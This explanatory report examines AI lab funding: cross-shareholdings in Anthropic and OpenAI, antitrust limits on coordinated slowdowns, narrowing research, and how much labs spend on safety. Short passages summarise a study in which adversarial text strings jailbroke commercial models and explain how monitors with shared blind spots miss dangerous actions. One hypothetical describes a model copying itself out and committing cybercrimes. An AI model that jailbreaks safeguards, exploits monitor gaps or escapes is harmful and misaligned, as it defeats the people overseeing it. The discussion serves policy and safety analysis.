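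Anthropic (2026) announced that seven suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26 billion of its non-voting stock alongside its public offering. The suppliers provided 22 percent of the $117.6 billion the company raised for itself, including the banks' extra shares. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each.

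| Investor | In Anthropic | In another frontier lab | Its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, or 23.6% if it converts its notes | $15 billion in OpenAI, and $35 billion more on conditions | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% | 6.1% of SpaceX before it bought xAI | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion placement | About 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025 | MAI |
| Nvidia | $10 billion in the placement | $30 billion in OpenAI | Nemotron |
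| Sequoia | Size not public | OpenAI and xAI, sizes not public | None |

The OpenAI figures are less certain because OpenAI has not published a prospectus. The amounts for Amazon and Nvidia come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At the $852 billion valuation, Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5 percent of the company and Amazon's first $15 billion about 1.8 percent. Microsoft's 27 percent stake comes from its quarterly report, as summarized by Game Industry Library (2026). The spring round would have diluted that stake to 23 or 24 percent unless Microsoft bought more.

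Google's stake in SpaceX appears in a disclosure that SpaceX had to file in Alaska, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). SpaceX probably diluted that stake when it bought xAI and went public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) also counts Google among OpenAI's shareholders, but Tarre's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026) doesn't include Google in its list of investors in OpenAI's spring round.

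At least 95 investors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic by September, according to PitchBook data in the same Inquirer article. They make up about 41 percent of OpenAI's investors and 32 percent of Anthropic's, and include Sequoia, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter. Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, but the labs' need for money weakened that custom, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). The count includes investors who bought second-hand shares, and no filing gives the size of most stakes. Most are probably small, whereas a single venture firm owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when it went public in 2012.

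### What a stake does to the incentive to compete

The standard model assumes that a company with a stake in a rival maximizes

own profit + λ × rival's profit,

where λ (lambda) is the share of the rival that it owns. For Google and Anthropic, λ is about 0.13. If Google takes a dollar of profit from Anthropic, its stake loses 13 cents and it comes out 87 cents ahead. If half of the dollar comes from OpenAI's customers instead, the cost is less than 7 cents. Google still has almost every reason to compete.

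Amazon has more at stake in Anthropic than its 14.6 percent shareholding, because it also holds notes that convert into shares. Technopolis News reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. The shares sold for $83 in the flotation. A contractual cap stops Amazon from converting while it owns more than 12 percent of Anthropic, but if it expects to convert eventually, the value of the notes should move almost exactly with the share price. In that case, each dollar of profit taken from Anthropic costs Amazon about 24 cents.

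The toy contest between two labs suggests how Google's stake in Anthropic could affect a race. If one lab owns 13.4 percent of the other, it slows by about 7 percent and its rival by about 2 percent, and the risk of disaster falls from 33.3 to 31.8 percent. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so in this model it would slow only because Google does.

For an outside investor such as Sequoia, the formula needs an extra step, because the investor doesn't run either company. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, assume that managers serve their shareholders in proportion to their votes. The weight that a lab puts on its rival's profit is then

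λ = Σ (votes × stake in the rival) / Σ (votes × stake in the lab),

with each sum running over all the lab's shareholders.

Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of each of two labs, and nobody else owns more than 0.01 percent of either or holds shares in both. With one vote per share, λ, the weight each lab gives its rival's profit relative to its own, is at least 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.000095), or about 0.96. Each lab would give its rival's profit almost as much weight as its own because, in the model, the largest shareholder is effectively in charge, even with 5 percent of the votes. If one lab's founders instead hold a tenth of its shares and, through a special class of stock, an extra 50.1 percent of the votes, that lab's λ drops to about 0.02.

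Anthropic's founders have an arrangement like this, and its strategic partners' shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). So the model predicts that Google competes slightly less hard with Anthropic, while Anthropic competes as hard as before.

### Evidence from airlines and drug start-ups

The best-known evidence that common ownership changes behaviour comes from American airlines, where the same few fund managers hold large stakes. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared fares on the same routes as ownership changed over time and concluded that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate owners. To rule out other causes, they also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed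 who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel.

*Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) reanalysed the fares. The measure in the original study combines the formula above with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. When Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone separated the parts, they found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. Passenger shares can change for the same reasons as fares, for example when a low-fare competitor leaves a route. The results also depended on how much control shareholders were assumed to have while an airline was bankrupt. Nobody has shown how a fund manager would get an airline to raise the fare on a particular route.

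Venture funds are closely involved with the companies they invest in. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied drug start-ups developing competing treatments. When one start-up pulled ahead, a lagging rival was more likely to hold its project back, receive less money or switch to something else if the two shared a venture investor. The investor saved the cost of developing two similar drugs.

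A venture firm can do this to a small drug company because it often has a board seat and a say in the next funding round. It doesn't have that influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, because either lab could replace any one fund. The finding applies better to younger labs, since a fund with a large stake in OpenAI might let a struggling newcomer that it also backs close.

### A softer race or more racers

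A fund with equal stakes in all three labs in Gan's model would favour the common rule's slow pace, because a catastrophe would damage all its stakes and it wouldn't care which lab won. But a fund with small stakes and few votes can't impose that pace.

The largest investors with stakes in rival labs are also suppliers, so they gain when several labs bid for chips and computing time. Amazon, for example, has invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reports that Amazon will provide most of the money it promised OpenAI only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Those conditions give OpenAI a reason to move quickly.

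Investment from rivals may also have kept Anthropic in the race. More than 20 venture firms turned it down in its early years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Amazon and Google have since put in about $51 billion, by Lichtenberg's count. In the toy contest, adding a third lab raises the risk of disaster by more than four times as much as Google's stake lowers it. In Polborn's model, however, a third lab can make the race safer.

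Shared investors could also carry information between labs. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms, and might use what they learn about its operations in their own competing products. Sales through those partners' marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sequoia Capital is Reportedly Joining Anthropic’s Latest Funding Round* notes that venture firms traditionally backed one company per market, partly to protect such secrets. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to back both OpenAI and Anthropic, asked both chief executives for permission.

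Information leaks could intensify the race or ease it. They shrink the leader's lead, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead leaves less room to be careful. But Fudenberg and Koh find that labs restrain themselves more easily when each can see what the other is doing. Google's view of Anthropic's business has only the first effect, because Anthropic can't see Google's in return.

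An investor might also share good safety practices between labs, such as a test that one lab has found useful. Labs already have more direct ways to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

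### Antitrust scrutiny of the stakes

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report in January 2025 on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC noted that the partnerships together involved more than $20 billion and that each cloud company also developed its own AI. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that such deals could lock start-ups in, deprive others of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

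The report was a study and accused nobody of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners backed it only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*), and Ferguson became chair three days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025) describes the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain. The Justice Department had also asked a court to make Google sell its Anthropic stake, as part of a case about internet search, but it dropped the request in March 2025.

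The stakes have grown since then, and when Anthropic went public in November 2026, two competitors held 28 percent of the company. According to Lichtenberg, Khan told Axios that month that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The owners have no votes, which gives them some legal protection. American merger law exempts shares bought solely as an investment, as long as the buyer doesn't use them to reduce competition.

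Board seats are harder to defend. Osipov reports that Donald Harrison, an Alphabet executive, joined SpaceX's board in 2015. American law generally forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions when their competing sales are small. This hardly mattered until SpaceX, a rocket company, bought xAI and became a competitor of Google in AI.

### Limits on agreements to slow down

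A lab is free to slow down on its own and hope that others follow. An agreement between labs to slow down is legally riskier, because American courts often treat an agreement to restrict output much like price fixing. A shared investor adds to the risk, because if it told each lab that the other would wait, a court could treat the two decisions as a single agreement arranged through the investor.

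In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce production. The fund managers denied it, but in 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department supported the states' legal arguments, and a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. Funds that pressed several labs to train fewer models might face a similar claim.

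Labs that agree to slow down for safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that defended a slowdown by arguing that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument, though they could try to show that a short pause for testing leads to better products.

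Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter useful cooperation. Some of the forms of cooperation he lists are riskier than others, since testing each other's models or reporting accidents need not limit what anyone sells, but a joint pause when models cross a danger threshold clearly might. He proposes official guidance and new legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. The labs may have used the law as an excuse not to cooperate, since antitrust concerns didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's models.

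Competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and obeying that law is not a conspiracy. Investors with stakes in several labs could therefore support such a law with much less risk than if they arranged a slowdown privately.

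## Whether concentrated money narrows the range of research

Owning stakes in three rival labs protects an investor if one lab is badly managed, but not if all three rely on the same idea and it fails. OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60 percent of American venture money in the first half of 2026, according to Axios. Both build large language models on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Critics fear that funding this concentrated keeps other ideas from getting a fair trial. Computer science research seems to have narrowed, but the evidence that money caused this is weak.

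### What to count

Technical diversity means how many different research approaches receive serious funding, and how evenly that funding is spread among them. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) divides diversity into variety (the number of approaches), balance (how evenly effort is spread across them) and disparity (how different they are from each other).

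One common measure combines all three. It is the average difference, scored from 0 to 1, between the approaches funded by two randomly chosen dollars of research money. Five equally funded and completely different approaches score 0.8. If one of them gets 80 percent of the money and the others get 5 percent each, the score drops to 0.35. Five equally funded approaches that are nearly copies, with a difference of 0.1 between any two, score 0.08.

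The result also depends on whether one counts model designs, safety methods or organisations. Ten new labs that all train transformers would increase the diversity of organisations but not of designs. Labs with the same design can still use different safety methods. One might study its model's internal workings while another monitors what its model does.

### When five ideas beat one

Suppose five approaches to a problem each have a 20 percent chance of working, independently of each other. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 67 percent. If five teams all pursue the same approach, and success depends only on the approach, the chance of success is 20 percent.

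The usual reply is that money improves the odds. Five teams on one approach can share tools, catch each other's mistakes and afford a larger experiment. To do better than five independent approaches, they would have to raise the chance of success from 20 to more than 67 percent. They need less than that if the five approaches have a weakness in common, or if each gets too little money:

| How the effort is spread | Chance that something works |
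|---|---|
| Five teams on one approach | 20%, plus whatever the extra money adds |
| Five independent approaches, 20% each | 67% |
| Five approaches that all depend on one uncertain premise | 46% |
| Five independent approaches, each with its odds halved by thin funding | 41% |

The third row assumes that the premise has a 50 percent chance of being true and that, if it is true, each approach has a 40 percent chance of working. If thin funding cuts each approach's odds to 4 percent, spreading the money gives an 18 percent chance of success, slightly worse than concentrating it. For frontier models, where a serious trial can cost billions, a fund that spreads its money too thinly may not test any approach properly.

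These calculations also assume that one success is enough and that failures do no harm. Those assumptions fit a search for safety methods, but not the deployment of powerful models. If each of five model designs has an independent 5 percent chance of a catastrophic hidden flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 23 percent. The case for diversity is therefore stronger for safety methods than for the models that labs release.

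### What the measurements show

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure the diversity of AI research. The researchers took 1.84 million papers posted to a large online archive by August 2020 and identified those on AI by their subject labels and vocabulary. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics, and the researchers dropped 193 of these, mostly because they were too generic.

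The study measured the diversity of research topics in three ways: the balance between topics, the total distance between topics regardless of their size, and a combination of balance and distance. On the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning (neural networks with many layers) took off, and stopped rising in 2017. That is more of a plateau than a narrowing, although some checks with other methods showed a late decline.

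Papers with at least one author from a company covered a narrower range than other papers on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and deep learning hardware, and did less on health, ethics and law. The gap was less certain when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. Only 5 of their 18 estimates showed companies as narrower at the usual level of statistical significance. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which work closely with companies, were among the narrowest organisations.

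Company papers may influence what others study. They received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after adjusting for topic and year. But citations can't show that companies pulled other researchers towards their topics, and Klinger and colleagues don't claim that they did. They also point out that not all diversity is valuable, since some academics keep using old methods only because they lack the skills or computers to change.

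In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. The topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards, at a time when Klinger and colleagues found diversity rising. The findings most likely differ because of the choice of papers. Few AI researchers used the online archive before 2012, so its early papers represent the field poorly, whereas the journals had covered older methods such as expert systems all along. Neither study found diversity rising in the last years it covers.

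The only measurements that run through 2025 are for computer science as a whole. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of randomly paired papers and found that computer science papers became more alike almost every year from 2015 to 2025. They attribute this to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI. Such measures can mislead, because in their results for biomedicine, much of the apparent increase in similarity came from standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions.

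Bekkerman and colleagues found that the narrowing of research began long before the huge funding rounds of 2025 and 2026, and has slowed slightly since 2021. If those rounds were the main cause, it should have sped up as the money arrived. The simpler explanation is that deep learning worked, and both researchers and investors moved towards it.

Companies also pay for less published research than people might expect from their fame. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that named an industry funder rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public bodies and charities funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The figures for industry are minimums, because many authors don't acknowledge a company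 that employs them, and companies may have moved some of their work to their own websites.

A more basic limitation of all these studies is that they measure published topics, not the designs that labs pay to develop. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracked AI topics from 2020 to 2025 and found attention moving towards safety, AI agents and models that combine text with images, while machine translation levelled off or shrank. Research on all of these topics can use transformers, so topics could become more varied while nearly everyone uses the same design. The data also leave out labs that publish nothing.

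### Why the leading design attracts more money

Hardware may narrow the range of research, whatever investors prefer. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often succeed because they suit the available computers. Researchers had most of the components of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Deep learning became practical only when researchers used graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

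Chip makers now design for neural networks directly, which makes the favoured approach cheaper and puts others at a greater disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a computer vision design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. In 2020 a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so a manufacturer needed to be confident of demand years later. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers. Concentrating on designs that suit the hardware can speed up progress, but it may also lock in the transformer at the expense of designs that would be better in the long run, such as models that produce a whole text at once and then refine it.

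Researchers still have some influence over which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop methods for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build them. A large lab can do more because it can order chips for its own designs.

Concentrated financing probably strengthens the effect of hardware on research through long contracts. If Anthropic's researchers found a better design that ran badly on the chips it has ordered, the company would still owe its suppliers much of the $900 billion it has promised them. A new lab without such contracts could adopt the design more easily, but it would have to find suitable chips and the money to buy them.

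The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a reason why markets neglect alternatives even when the hardware is neutral. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, explains it with electric cars. When few people wanted electric cars, an inventor who improved them could expect little immediate profit. By the time a mass market arrived, other inventors would probably have improved on that work and would earn most of the profit.

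Suppose a better alternative to the transformer would cost $100 million to develop and has a 20 percent chance of being needed in ten years, when it would be worth $1 billion to society. Its expected value to society is $200 million, which is more than it costs, so it should be developed. But if competitors will have copied or improved on it by then, and the inventor can keep only 30 percent of the value, the inventor expects $60 million, which is less than the cost, and won't develop it. More money for the AI sector as a whole wouldn't fix this, because investors would still earn more from the leading design.

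Races between labs narrow research further. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economists Bryan and Lemus in which competing firms choose research that pays off quickly over research that would eventually be worth more. A lab that expects a rival to succeed within months is unlikely to pursue an idea that needs five years.

Some people pursue alternatives anyway, because they believe in an idea more than most investors do. A boom may help them find backers. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that the companies investors fund in hot markets are more original.

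### Labs founded on other ideas

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the largest test of whether concentrated capital will fund an alternative. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), although its reported funding rounds add up to about $8 billion. About $5 billion came from Nvidia.

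Sutskever argues that AI is returning to an "age of research", in which larger models still bring progress but no longer the large gains of the past decade. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the previous age of research to 2012–2020 and the age of scaling to 2020–2025. Sutskever's main complaint is that current models generalise much worse than people, meaning they cope badly with unfamiliar situations.

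It isn't clear how different SSI's method is. 机器之心 notes that the company had published no research in its first two years. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes SSI's path as completely different from today's large language models, while Globes calls its first product a language model that will compete with Claude and GPT. Globes also reports a rumour that the model keeps learning after training by changing its own weights (the numbers that determine its answers) as it reads. That would be an important change in how models learn, but their design could stay much the same. Nvidia says it invested after "rare access" to SSI's research, which it describes only as a new research direction.

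Even if SSI's approach is completely different, it has barely changed the balance of funding. If the $217 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026 counts as money for one approach and SSI's $7 billion as money for another, the two-dollar measure is 0.06, compared with 0.5 for an even split. But an alternative can be useful with a smaller share if it has enough for a fair trial, and SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year of Nvidia's investment, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

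Other new labs differ from the leaders to varying degrees. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 for AMI Labs, which builds "world models". These learn to predict how a simplified internal representation of a situation will change, instead of predicting the next word. LeCun has argued for years that language models are a dead end, so AMI Labs is probably the clearest case of investors funding a rival idea, though it also relies on neural networks. Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral add more to the number of labs than to the variety of designs. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025, but its first product helps customers adapt existing language models. The French company Mistral, which raised about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 according to Huxiu, also builds language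 models.

The alternatives often have the same backers as the leading labs. Alphabet and Nvidia were investing in SSI in April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that concentrated money narrows research, because a rich supplier can afford to back several ideas and has good reason to if one of them might make its other investments worthless.

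The money still comes with conditions that may narrow what a lab does. 余 reports that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until the deal moved it to Nvidia's, and that Nvidia used the same mix of money and computing power with Thinking Machines. SSI's investors are also reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, the kind of pressure the company was founded to avoid.

### Whether labs with one design fail together

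If all the leading labs use similar models, a flaw in one may appear in all of them. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of apparently meaningless text that made open models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models they had not used to develop the attack. The attacks worked up to 84 percent of the time on two OpenAI models, but only about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude. So models with broadly the same design can share a weakness, but differences in training or safeguards may matter a great deal.

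Shared flaws matter most when one model checks another. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about 5 percent, so the second monitor adds much less protection than it seems to.

The same problem could affect research as AI systems do more of it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that people who rely on the same system make correlated errors. In one experiment it cites, ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories as a group more alike. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) warns that models trained on the same literature may undervalue the same unusual ideas when they propose and review research. If every lab used similar models to check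 its safety work, reviews that seem independent could all miss the same mistake.

However, similar systems also let all labs benefit from one safety finding. If a lab discovers how to detect deception in a transformer, its rivals can probably adapt the method, whereas five unrelated designs might need five separate discoveries. Because there are few safety researchers, this benefit could outweigh the risk of shared flaws. It depends on labs publishing their findings and on outsiders being able to study models like those the labs use.

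A new design can also make existing safety work obsolete. Developers test today's models before release partly on the assumption that the weights won't change afterwards. If SSI's model rewrites its weights as it reads, test results may no longer apply a few days later. Globes reports that earlier attempts at this kind of learning sometimes destroyed a model's safety restraints, although the experts it cites believe SSI has solved this problem. Funders who want more designs should therefore expect to pay for safety research on each one.

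### Who pays the people who study safety

Labs employ many of the leading safety researchers, and people who got rich from labs may soon fund many of the rest. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many employees also plan to donate shares. Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health, but a tenth of the company's $2 billion charge for matching donations would still be $200 million for AI safety.

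This money could narrow the range of questions researchers study, even if no donor asks for a particular answer. A donor who has worked at Anthropic is likely to value tests that labs can use and research that makes models easier to control. A group that wants Anthropic to stop training new models may seem less sensible to that donor, and would also threaten the value of any Anthropic shares the donor still holds. If researchers know this, some will choose topics that donors are more likely to fund.

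There is evidence that companies have close ties to their critics, but less evidence of how those ties affect research. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59 percent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. That doesn't show that the money changed any conclusions. Google's opposition to a paper on the risks of large language models is a more direct case. Klinger and colleagues say it led to the dismissal of two leaders of Google's ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, though Google said that Gebru had resigned. An employer has much more power over a researcher than a donor does, so the case is better evidence about research inside labs than about charities that lab employees fund.

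Donors from the labs don't all think alike, either. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools that could slow their own industry. Donors who sell their Anthropic shares no longer lose money if the company slows down, though they may keep the views they formed there. Governments and older foundations also fund some safety research, and a group with several kinds of funder risks less by offending one of them.

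A funder who wants to protect research on unpopular questions could give grants that last several years and let people without ties to the labs choose the recipients. Outsiders could also compare the growth of groups that call for binding limits on labs with that of equally capable groups whose tests the labs use voluntarily. If the groups calling for limits grow more slowly, and the gap is widest among groups that depend on lab wealth, the donors' preferences are a likely cause.

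## Whether more money buys more safety

Donors can pay for safety research outside the labs, but only a lab can delay the release of its own model for another month of tests. A rich lab can cover the cost of that delay more easily than a poor one, but it can also buy more chips for its next model. Raising more money doesn't determine whether a lab will spend it on longer testing or on chips.

### Why safety spending is hard to count

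Safety investment means the money, computing power, staff and time that a lab uses to lower the chance that its models cause serious harm. It is hard to measure because the same work often serves both safety and product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A lab could record the cost as safety, as product development or as some of each.

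In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish accounts of their computing power every two weeks. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This rule suits their aim of checking whether labs have really slowed down, but it would probably classify less of a lab's computing power as safety work than the lab itself would.

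Time spent on safety is even harder to measure. Anthropic has told investors that it sometimes delayed releases, or limited who could use a new model at first, so that safety measures could keep up. The cost of such a delay is mostly lost sales, which don't appear in any safety budget.

Each measure is also incomplete. Anthropic says safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so a lab could have many safety researchers but use only a small share of its computing power for safety. All these measures also cover only what a lab puts in, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much a given piece of safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

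### Safety that sells and safety that doesn't

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sorts accidents by whether they harm the lab's customers or outsiders, and by whether the harm is small and frequent or rare and very large. A chatbot giving a customer bad advice is an example of small, frequent harm to customers. An example of rare, very large harm to outsiders is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside computers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone can shut it down.

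Competition gives labs a good reason to prevent small, frequent accidents that hurt customers. For example, models that state false things as fact are a risk for banks, so banks use them less, and a lab that solved the problem would win a lot of business. This kind of safety work pays for itself, so a lab with more money will probably do more of it without outside pressure.

Work against rare disasters has a much weaker commercial case. Customers can't see whether a lab has cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, so they won't pay extra for it. Rivals can often copy the research. A racing lab also wants results within months, but this work may not be useful for years, if ever. The article supports its claim of neglect with a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question's examples included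 everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". These results fit the claim only loosely, and the article's author works for a company that insures AI.

A richer lab also has more financial reason to prevent harm, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, and removing the danger would be worth up to that much to society. In early 2025, when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion, its owners' expected loss would have been only $60 million a year. At the $1.75 trillion valuation of its first day on the stock market, that loss would have been $1.75 billion a year.

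By this calculation, investors' enthusiasm has multiplied Anthropic's financial incentive to prevent a disaster by almost 30, though the incentive is still less than a fifth of what it should be. The calculation assumes that the owners would lose everything in a disaster. They would lose less if courts couldn't establish who was responsible or if the government rescued the company.

Larger labs may also have more reason to pay for safety measures that have a one-time cost. If a new monitoring system costs $100 million and prevents accidents that would cost a lab 0.5 percent of its sales, it is worth building for a lab that sells $70 billion a year but not for one that sells $10 billion. Evidence from other industries is mixed. The insurance article cites one study that found more spending on pollution control in concentrated industries and a later study that contradicts it.

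### What Anthropic's figures show

The best public figure on safety spending comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company divides its computing power and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures in future. Safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers a single week, and staff labelled the work as best they could. Anthropic doesn't normally plan its computing power by type of work, so it has no earlier records for comparison.

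Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If the other 73 percent all went to research, safety got 6 percent of that, which is about 4.4 percent of the total, or roughly $440 million for the quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's internal use.

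By this estimate, Anthropic now spends about as much on computing for safety work in three months as the $433 million it spent on all computing in 2023. More money has almost certainly bought more safety research in absolute terms. Nobody has published a comparable figure for an earlier year, so it is unknown whether safety's share has grown. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and 6 percent is far below that.

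Public accounts of the kind Dean and Larsen propose would show how the safety share changes, but perhaps not very precisely. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a lab tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to catch a lab that secretly keeps racing, but the error is about as large as the safety share itself.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to do the work.

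OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Money was not obviously scarce, since Microsoft had committed about $10 billion to OpenAI at the start of 2023.

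Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing power would soon have been a small share of its total. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and Josh You estimates that its spending on computing has roughly tripled each year since. If its computing power grew at the same rate, the promised amount would have been 6.7 percent of the total after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. A lab growing this fast has to promise a share of its future computing power if it wants the promise to last, and outsiders need some way to check whether the lab keeps it.

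### Staff, testing time and outside grades

Figures on safety staff are less complete. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety and security work in late 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many people worked on safety before or what share of the staff they make up. Staff numbers will also become a poorer measure of safety work as AI does more of it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for a further check, and only the 50 or so most serious reach a human reviewer.

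Labs publish even less about testing time. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week. The insurance article mentions other reports that leading labs rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. These are anecdotes, and journalists are more likely to hear about rushed tests than about thorough ones. Labs could provide better evidence, without giving away secrets, by publishing how many days each model spent in testing and how many outsiders had access to it.

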